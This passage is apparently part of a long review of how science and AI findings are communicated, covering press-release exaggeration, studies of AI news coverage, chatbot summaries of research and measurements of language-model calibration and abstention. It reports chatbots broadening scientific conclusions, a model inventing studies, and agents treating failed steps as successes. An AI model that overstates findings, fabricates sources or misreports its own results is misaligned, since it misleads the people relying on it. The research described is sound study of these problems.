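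The same weakness affects the trial's result on coverage. News outlets covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had assigned them to the new wording, but most of the releases assigned to it were unchanged, so the trial could have missed a real drop in coverage. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by content, coverage of those with and without matching claims differed by only two percentage points, and releases with a sentence about cause got more coverage than the rest (66% against 52%). Neither analysis provides evidence that caution reduces coverage much.

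### Whether press offices became more careful

The control releases were better than the researchers had expected. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the participating offices' releases on observational studies carried an explicit caveat about cause. By the time of the trial, more than 30% of their drafts had one before anyone suggested adding it. The offices may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching, or they may have joined the trial because they were already changing.

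Bratton and colleagues looked for a wider change in their 2020 study. The original Cardiff paper had attracted a lot of attention when the *BMJ* published it in December 2014. Among press releases on correlational studies from the 20 universities and the *BMJ*, the share that overstated the evidence for cause and effect fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015.

Publicity may have shamed press offices into being more careful, but the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate in 2011 was 19%, about halfway between the two later figures. If the true rate was close to 20% all along, the 2014 sample may have been high by chance and the 2015 sample low. The two samples totaled only 98 releases, and Bratton and colleagues accept that chance could explain the whole difference.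 A comparison with press offices that had never heard of the Cardiff study would have been more informative.

In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (2020), Yu, Wang and colleagues, an independent team, used software to classify far more releases than people could code by hand. They found exaggerated causal claims in 22% of releases on observational studies. The rate declined slightly over time, which fits a gradual improvement better than a sudden one.

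### What readers make of caveats

A caveat that reaches the news helps only if readers notice it. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave online participants short news stories based on real press releases. The stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, the same caveat with a specific reason, or no caveat. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the researchers as about 14 points less confident with the general caveat than with none, and 19 points less confident with the specific one. A second group found all three versions equally interesting, and a third found them equally easy to understand.

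The next experiment used caveats that described no real limitation. After a story about testosterone and empathy, for example, participants read that "one caveat" was that testosterone had also increased activity in a part of the brain involved in seeing faces. Participants still rated the researchers as about 6 points less confident. The ratings did not fall when the same information began with a phrase such as "in an exciting development".

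Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers will not understand it. But if, as their result may suggest, the word "caveat" is enough to make a finding seem doubtful, a routine warning will make readers doubt sound results as well as shaky ones, and they may not learn what the problem is. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* argues that stock phrases such as "a single study showed" can instead leave readers too certain of the result.

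The experiments also measured how confident the researchers seemed, not what participants believed about testosterone or would do about it, and these may differ. In other psychological experiments, people often kept relying on information after reading a correction to it. A caveat at the end of a story might likewise have little effect on readers' beliefs.

Bott and colleagues asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to decide which press releases deserved a story. Neither caveats nor cautious headlines made a detectable difference to their choices, though working editors may be less tolerant of them. The students sometimes gave a caveat as a reason for rejecting a release, but they mentioned the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience far more often.

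### Making scientists answer for their press releases

Goldacre, a doctor and writer who campaigns against bad science, thought guidelines would achieve little because press offices and scientists already ignored them. In the editorial that accompanied the 2014 study, he proposed that every academic press release name its authors, including the scientists responsible. The journal would publish the release alongside the paper, where other researchers could see it, and would print letters correcting it, as it does for papers. A scientist who exaggerated in a release would then risk the same embarrassment as one who exaggerated in a paper.

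Goldacre also suggested, half seriously, that someone should use the Cardiff team's published data to name the worst offenders, and that a permanent public ranking might change behaviour. One reader soon replied with a basic analysis of the data. Another warned against treating the problem as individual misconduct, since universities reward academics for publicity. Naming authors would counter that incentive but not remove it. The trial and the reader experiments did not test any of these proposals, so it is not known whether embarrassment would change behaviour.

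### What carries over to AI

Journalists who write about AI are also short of time, so they probably depend on press releases much as health journalists do. The same habit appears in coverage of plastic in the ocean. Aike Vonk studied dozens of press releases and more than a hundred news articles on that subject, and says in Utrecht University's *How universities themselves contribute to the spread of misinformation* that newspapers often largely copy what universities send them. A caveat such as "the team tested one model, in May 2025" is short enough for journalists to copy too.

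But much AI news begins with a company's blog post. The company may have built the model, designed the test, written the paper and chosen the headline. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that research suggests industry sources tend to lead reporting on AI and journalists often take their claims at face value. Goldacre's remedy would be weaker here because a company's communications staff have less to fear from academics' disapproval. Companies can still choose to be careful, as OpenAI did when it corrected common misunderstandings in its post on hallucination.

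The Cardiff method also needs a paper as a baseline, and some company announcements have none. Many AI papers are preprints, which researchers post online before peer review and can revise after the news stories appear, so a coder would have to decide which version the journalist should have followed.

When a claim about AI comes from a paper, the paper's own language may be inflated. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that sensational words became about 50% more common in the abstracts of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2015 and 2024. A press release with wording that would have exaggerated a paper's findings in 2015 might therefore match the wording of its paper today.

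Age is a bigger problem for AI findings than for health findings, because a model's failure may be gone in two years, while a correlation between wine and cancer will usually still be there. Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and the gap was growing. However, they had to estimate most of the test dates, and the gap was only about a third as large in the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known score. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine gave the date of the test. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

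A journalist could copy such an abstract faithfully and still mislead readers about current systems, and the story would not count as exaggerated under the Cardiff rules. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests on newer models, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions were out of date. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors, covering details such as the model's version and settings. Press officers could then include these details in press releases, though they might not.

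The Cardiff coders also looked only for claims that were stronger than the paper's. To study AI news, they would have to look for understated claims too, and they would need a scale for claims about ability. Causal language has a rough order from "linked to" to "causes", and a study's design indicates how strong a wording it supports. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. "The model can write working code" might mean that it succeeded once in a hundred tries or nearly every time.

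*RIGOURATE* (2026) describes software that scores whether the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction go beyond the evidence in the rest of it. This could help detect exaggeration in the papers that news stories are compared against, but a news story can distort several details at once. "AI fails at diagnosis" may understate what the best current model can do while overstating how many models the researchers tested. People coding news stories would have to score the model, the task, the date and the success rate separately.

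## What AI coverage says when it is counted

Researchers who analyze the content of AI news have mostly recorded whether stories present AI as good or bad, which risks they mention, whom they quote and whether they describe models as having minds. These are simpler to score than whether a story reports the model, task, date and success rate. Researchers disagree on whether the press is cautious or mainly optimistic.

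### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including whether it gave more weight to AI's benefits or its costs. They also looked for hype rhetoric, such as comparing AI to the mastery of fire, and for disappointment rhetoric, meaning complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations.

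Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37%. Most articles contained neither hype nor rhetoric of disappointment, and disappointment was more common than hype. The hype was usually a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry with a stake in the product. Just over half of the articles described technical shortcomings, and slightly more described AI working well. Only five mentioned the fear of massive job losses, and few mentioned a threat to human existence.

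The balance depended heavily on the newspaper and on whom the journalist quoted.

| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoting such people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

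People with a stake included university researchers describing systems they were building. The pattern fits the complaint that reporters repeat what developers tell them, but it doesn't prove that adding a critic would change a story's tone. A reporter investigating a scandal is more likely to look for critics than one covering a product launch. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the *New York Times* emphasized costs, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

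### Language that gives models minds

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) covers 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Software picked out the 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models, and then the 2,188 sentences in those articles that had a model as the grammatical subject. Coders marked whether each sentence presented the model as acting by itself ("ChatGPT wrote the essay") and whether it described the model as having a mind ("ChatGPT thinks").

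About 45% of the articles on language models presented the models as acting by themselves, but only 8.8% described them as having thoughts or similar mental states, and none described them as having feelings. The use of mental language varied between outlets but not significantly between regions. Journalists also used it for different purposes. For example, a journalist who calls chatbots "bullshitters" is using a human trait to attack them.

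Only about 6% of the sentences denied that a model could act or think. The claim that models "cannot know what they know" is roughly this kind of denial, so such claims were probably a small part of the coverage, though a few prominent headlines could still reach many people.

### Which risks get covered

Allaham and colleagues looked only at harms. They collected 31,252 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize every negative effect of AI described in them. The model found 36,793 effects in 12,385 of the articles and sorted them into seven categories of risk. On a sample of 300 effects, its classifications agreed well with the researchers'. The collection left out most articles behind paywalls, so it represents free news better than newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal*.

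In the United States, 37% of the articles covered social, economic and environmental harms, and 31% covered malicious use. Only 20% covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which includes both reliability risks, such as a chatbot with flimsy safeguards, and capability risks, such as an AI that escapes human control. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about what AI systems lacked, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about dangerous capabilities that might cause mass harm or extinction. Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with examples rather than counts.

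Malicious use came up in 43% of articles in right-leaning outlets, but some of those were about governments making AI "woke" or censoring conservatives. A high count in this category therefore doesn't mean readers heard much about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Health uses, from press releases to TikTok

In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how news stories, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit described the use of language models in health. They analyzed 21,773 items from December 2022 to December 2024, including 2,254 news stories and 634 press releases. They measured emotional tone with software that counts positive and negative words, and used a language model to code which risks each item mentioned.

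News was roughly neutral in tone on average, while the other four channels were positive. The discussion as a whole became more positive over the two years. News stories also mentioned risks more often than press releases did. For example, 79% of the stories raised a problem such as false or biased information, compared with 57% of the releases. Journalists covering language models may be more willing to add their own caveats than those in the Cardiff studies. But Zhou and colleagues did not match stories to releases, so the two may have covered different subjects.

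Fewer than 3% of the news stories explained that a language model generates text from probabilities instead of looking up stored facts. Readers were therefore likely to learn that chatbots make things up, but very unlikely to learn why. Without knowing the cause, they may find it hard to judge whether developers could reduce the problem.

### Why some studies find caution and others optimism

Studies differ on whether the press promotes AI. In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen described British coverage as a debate led by industry. Nielsen cites a later review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found the reporting more critical than people had assumed, despite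 some fascination with ChatGPT.

Much of the conflict comes from what researchers count. Vicsek and colleagues' results could support either side, because benefits outweighed costs in more articles than the reverse, but grand promises were rare. A story about software that helps a hospital schedule its nurses is positive without being hype. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) scores headlines for "AI anxiety", the sense that AI is autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. A headline saying that AI beats doctors for reasons nobody understands might count as a benefit in one study and as anxiety in the other. Software that counts emotional words has a different weakness, since a story about cancer will contain gloomy words regardless of what it says about AI.

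The choice of newspapers also affects the result. Almost half of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Benefits led costs by 46% to 37% in the full sample, but would have led by only 42% to 40% if the three newspapers had counted equally. In the other two newspapers combined, costs led by 46% to 34%. Studies of business newspapers and general newspapers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same year.

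It is less clear how the tone of coverage has changed over time. Vicsek and colleagues report that English-language coverage before ChatGPT mostly stressed benefits but had been growing more critical. Some later studies found more attention to risk, while another found that positive coverage still dominated. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* concludes that established American media have moved past their early optimism, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that discussions of AI in health grew more positive. To separate the effect of time from the effects of topic and method, researchers would have to code the same newspapers by the same rules before and after ChatGPT's release.

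Together, the studies do not support the claim that leading newspapers generally hype AI. The most cautious coverage came from a few prestigious newspapers, so the studies do not show that the wider press is sceptical.

### Tone is not accuracy

None of these studies can show whether the coverage was accurate, since a positive story may correctly report a real success and a negative one may generalize from a single failure. Vicsek and colleagues' coders recorded a benefit the same way whether the article called it possible or certain, so their figures cannot show whether journalists dropped qualifiers such as "might".

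Cautious coverage can also give readers a poor idea of what comes next. In June 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations" of AI. That may have been fair about the products then on sale, but ChatGPT appeared five months later. Vicsek and colleagues argue that articles about AI's present limits may lead readers to expect little change, though they did not test this on readers. If they are right, cautious coverage could leave people less prepared for capability risk even when it is accurate.

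Word counts can show some signs of simplification. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that the *New York Times* lacked clear, consistent definitions of AI technologies and used "chatbot" or "chatbots" 180 times in the articles it examined. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 82.5% of the articles on language models mentioned ChatGPT, while only 2.5% mentioned Anthropic's Claude. Readers may easily assume that ChatGPT's faults are shared by all language models.

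No study on the scale of the Cardiff work appears to have compared AI news with the papers behind it. The 634 press releases that Zhou and colleagues collected would be a good starting point, since many research releases identify the paper they describe.

One example shows what a study comparing university announcements with the papers they describe might find. *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026) is an announcement of *Disappointment or hype?* by Corvinus University of Budapest, the lead author's university. It opens by presenting the strong influence of media framing on expectations about AI as a research finding. Vicsek and colleagues argued for this influence, but they coded newspaper articles and did not measure anyone's expectations. The announcement stresses the sceptical tone of the coverage and omits that benefits outweighed costs in more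 articles than the reverse. It also calls the *New York Times* the most critical of the three newspapers, while the paper describes the *Washington Post* that way.

### Chatbots as summarizers

Readers who ask a chatbot to summarize research may never see the press release or the news story. Peters and Chin-Yee tested such summaries using 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

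Two coders looked for three kinds of broad claim in each text's account of the results:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, such as "surgery is associated with less cancer" instead of "was associated"
- a recommendation, such as "doctors should offer this therapy"

A text with at least one of these counted as broad. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and largely agreed. Peters and Chin-Yee then scored each model by subtracting the number of broad original abstracts from the number of broad summaries. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts were broad, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, so its score was 45 percentage points.

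Some of the changes are serious. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Other changes are slight. Even a switch from "was" to "is" counted, though laypeople may read the two in much the same way.

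Like the Cardiff team, Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard and did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They counted a summary as too broad if it contained even one broader claim, so longer summaries had more chances to be counted that way.

The comparison with human writers used summaries of the 100 full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarize research for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). But the specialists set a high standard. University press offices often exaggerate, and nobody has shown that chatbots exaggerate more than they do.

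### When the instruction is to be accurate

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, though the confidence interval ran from 1.11 to 3.26. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were broad, and 20 of the abstracts were already broad themselves.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
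|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They also tried only one wording, and a more specific instruction, such as "keep the past tense and the sample size", might work better. Setting the models to their least random output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but chatbot users usually can't change that setting.

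### What "up to 73%" refers to

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported that language models produce inaccurate conclusions "in up to 73 per cent of the cases". The figure comes from LLaMA 3.3 when it was told to avoid inaccuracies. It wrote 93 broad summaries, but only 20 of the original abstracts were broad, a difference of 73. This was the worst result for any model with any instruction, and scores for Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%. The paper's abstract is more careful, giving a range of 26% to 73% for three named models. The university also called summaries "inaccurate" when they were broader than the original, but the researchers had not tested accuracy. Its headline is fair, however, because most of the models did broaden conclusions significantly.

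Coverage also dropped the conditions on the comparison with human writers. A news release reproduced in Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* says that "some chatbots" were nearly five times more likely than humans to overgeneralize. The summary above it on the same page drops "some". Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* lists LLaMA among the models that did worse than experts, although the researchers had not compared LLaMA with experts. Both accounts say the result came from all 4,900 summaries, but the comparison used 600. These changes make chatbots in general look worse at summarizing than the evidence shows, which is underclaiming.

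### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to broaden conclusions more than older ones, though not always. With the simple request, for example, ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41 broad summaries of the medical abstracts, fewer than either GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT-4o. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models, but several studies are similar.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested whether models change how certain a scientific statement sounds when they paraphrase it or rewrite it as news. A Claude 4.5 model distorted certainty a lot on the first rewrite, and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano distorted it little. This is almost the reverse of the earlier ranking, in which Claude stayed closest to the originals. Both results may be right, since one concerns certainty and the other breadth, but readers can't assume that one company's models are always the safer choice.

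In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, researchers had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarize a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. The models' summaries did not differ significantly from experts' summaries, though a test on a single consensus could easily miss a modest difference. Jang and colleagues had two annotators check 223 machine-written statements of what AI papers contributed. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and at least partly supported the rest. Outright invention therefore seems rare when a model is given the paper, although a claim with some support can still be too broad.

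Models did worse at a harder task in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, which had GPT and Gemini draft updates to cancer treatment guidelines. Both often described modest effects as "practice-changing", and GPT invented 12 studies. Drafting a guideline means finding and weighing many studies, so these errors are weak evidence of how well the same models would summarize one paper.

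In later work on generics, Peters and colleagues found a possible reason for the broad summaries. Language models rated generic statements as applying more widely than either laypeople or scientists did. Repeating the 2025 test would be fairly easy, because Peters and Chin-Yee have published their texts and coding rules. Researchers could also add abstracts about AI, which the original sample of medical and general science journals was not designed to cover.

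## Do language models know what they know? What the measurements show

The claim that language models "cannot know what they know" mixes up four questions, which researchers study separately:

- Does a model's internal activity differ when its answer is wrong?
- Does the confidence that a model states match how often it is right?
- Does a model decline to answer when it would otherwise get the answer wrong?
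- Does a model become less confident after it fails?

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a headline about one result may mislead readers about the rest. Some research sounds similar but tests something else, such as a benchmark on belief and knowledge that checks whether models can separate what a person believes from what is true.

### How to measure calibration

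Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, then compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
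| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| All | 100 | 69 | 69% | | 7 points |

The total of 7 points is the weighted gap, which researchers call the expected calibration error. The model's average confidence is 72% and its accuracy is 69%, so it is overconfident by only 3 points overall. This is less than the weighted gap because underconfidence in the 30% group cancels out some of the overconfidence in the 90% group.

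A small gap doesn't by itself make confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has no calibration error if it gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. In this example, it would attach "69%" to every answer, which would not help anyone decide which ones to check.

Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The model in the table scores about 0.67.

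The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.198, slightly better than the 0.214 it would get if its stated confidence were always 69%.

### The 2022 study that said "mostly"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models much weaker than today's. They began with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the model gave each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated, but accuracy and calibration both got much worse when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above".

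Next, the researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. After seeing a few examples of the task, the largest model judged its own answers fairly well. The answers it rated as more likely true than false were correct far more often than its answers overall.

Finally, the team trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right. The team had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, and if 20 answers were right, trained it to predict a two-thirds chance of success. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86.

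The skill only partly carried over to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the same model scored 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.69 on writing short programs, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on completing stories. Its predicted chances of success on new tasks were often badly wrong, and usually too low. Training on more kinds of task raised the story score to 0.85 and the word-problem score to 0.75, even though the training still included no word problems.

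Kadavath and colleagues considered whether their models might be learning which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones they could answer themselves. They tested this by comparing two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions reflected more than general difficulty.

### Signals inside the model

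Since then, many researchers have looked for signs of error in a model's internal activity. They train a probe, a simple program that uses this activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. Probes often succeed, and some researchers have concluded that models have knowledge that their answers do not reveal.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of this seemingly hidden knowledge is already present in the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, but the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" is in the wrong place. Researchers can correct the cut-off without looking inside the model, and probes then add little, between 0.008 and 0.076 on a scale like AUROC's.

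The gap may be larger for agents. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied models that choose their next step from a record of earlier ones. Sometimes the record listed a failed step as successful. Probes detected these failures better than the model's own output scores did, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 1.00 across the situations tested. But finding a signal with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

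Question difficulty also complicates the results from probes. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes that read a model's activity early in its reasoning added little to predictions across different questions once the researcher accounted for each question's difficulty. The probes could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot explain.

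### Stated confidence

Chatbot users can't see a model's internal activity, so they have to rely on what it says. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 by asking them to state their confidence as a number, following an analysis plan made public in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

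That average depends heavily on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. An easier test might have led to a headline saying that AI is underconfident.

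To vary only the difficulty, the researchers gave models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also had to state the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers could calculate the true chance from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the models were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%.

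Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. They did much better than the other six on this task.

| Life expectancy task | Stated confidence | True chance of being right | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 3.7 points |
| Other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 15.0 points |

The reasoning models were therefore not overconfident on average in this task, though they too tended to be more overconfident on the harder versions. They may have seen the life tables in training, which would make the task easier than an unfamiliar one.

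ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always saying "25%". The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent models at the time.

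A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually stated 25% confidence on these, as they should if they were guessing, but they were right more often than that, so they counted as underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. One volunteer is too few to compare models with people in general, but the results contradict the idea that every leading model is overconfident.

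Most of this research uses English, and the results may not hold in other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages. The weighted gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 points for the confidence the models stated and 43 points for the probabilities behind their answers. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. Speakers of these African languages who rely on a chatbot's stated confidence could be badly misled, even if the chatbot is well calibrated in English.

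### How training changes confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and earns a reward for the right ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to guess, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. OpenAI's paper on hallucination criticizes the tests developers use to compare models for a similar reason.

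Damani and colleagues changed the reward to include the model's stated confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 90% scores 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, an average of 0.09. A stated confidence of 50% scores 0.75 or −0.25, an average of 0.25, so the model scores higher on average when its stated confidence matches its actual chance of being right.

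The model also gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When its stated confidence equals its chance of success *p*, its average reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers tried both rewards on a small model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They trained it on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on that kind of question and six others.

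| Weighted gap | Questions like those in training | Six other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53 points | 40 points |
| After the ordinary reward | 37 points | 46 points |
| After the new reward | 3 points | 21 points |

According to the paper's abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning "hurts calibration". Calibration did worsen on the six other kinds of question, but on questions like those in training, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank. The model probably hadn't become less confident, though. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, and near-certainty about every answer would produce the 37-point gap that remained. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

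The new reward barely reduced accuracy on the training task (62% against 63%). But a gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the result may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

MIT EECS's own account, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, makes a broader claim than the paper. It says that today's most capable reasoning models deliver every answer "with the same unshakable certainty, whether they're right or guessing". That may fairly describe the small model after ordinary training, but it understates the abilities of the most capable ones. On the life expectancy task, the average correlation between a reasoning model's stated confidence and its true chance of being right was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

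Training on human feedback can also affect calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way seemed badly calibrated, but that a single adjustment to their probabilities fixed most of the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that feedback training made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because it tends to favour confident answers.

### Confidence that matches the model's own doubt

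Some researchers have a different goal, which they call faithful calibration. They ask a model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. A model is faithful if its wording is confident when its answers agree and hedged when they don't. Faithful wording can alert users to inconsistent answers, but a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time also counts as faithful.

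Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, scored from 0 to 1 how well the uncertainty models express matches the consistency of their answers. Even with prompts designed to help, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as a weak match.

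Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, rewarding them partly for correctly judging how faithful their own confidence was. The models' scores rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and from 0.54 to 0.83, above those of the much larger models. After training, they still answered fewer questions correctly, 41% and 57%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The goal of matching a model's words to its internal confidence may be less clear than it sounds, because a model may not have a single level of confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimated models' internal confidence in three ways and got different results from the same reasoning.

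### Saying "I don't know"

The most recent results concern abstention. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, models can decline to answer difficult factual questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. A model that always declined would score 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

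Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its overall score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. The figures for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the rest. Someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer Fable 5.1, while a pharmacist would probably prefer Carbon.

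Models have improved quickly on this test, which is scored as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Carbon now scores 54, on a version without the questions that had become too easy. A 2025 headline saying that leading models were wrong about as often as they were right on hard factual questions could have been accurate then and badly out of date a year later.

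However, newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Training models to reason may not help either. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with many kinds of unanswerable question, on which such training often made models worse at abstaining.

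### After a failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

They then offered each model nine programming jobs in a row. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure and could turn any job down. The researchers chose jobs that the model had an even chance of completing, so a model that accepted every job would break even on average.

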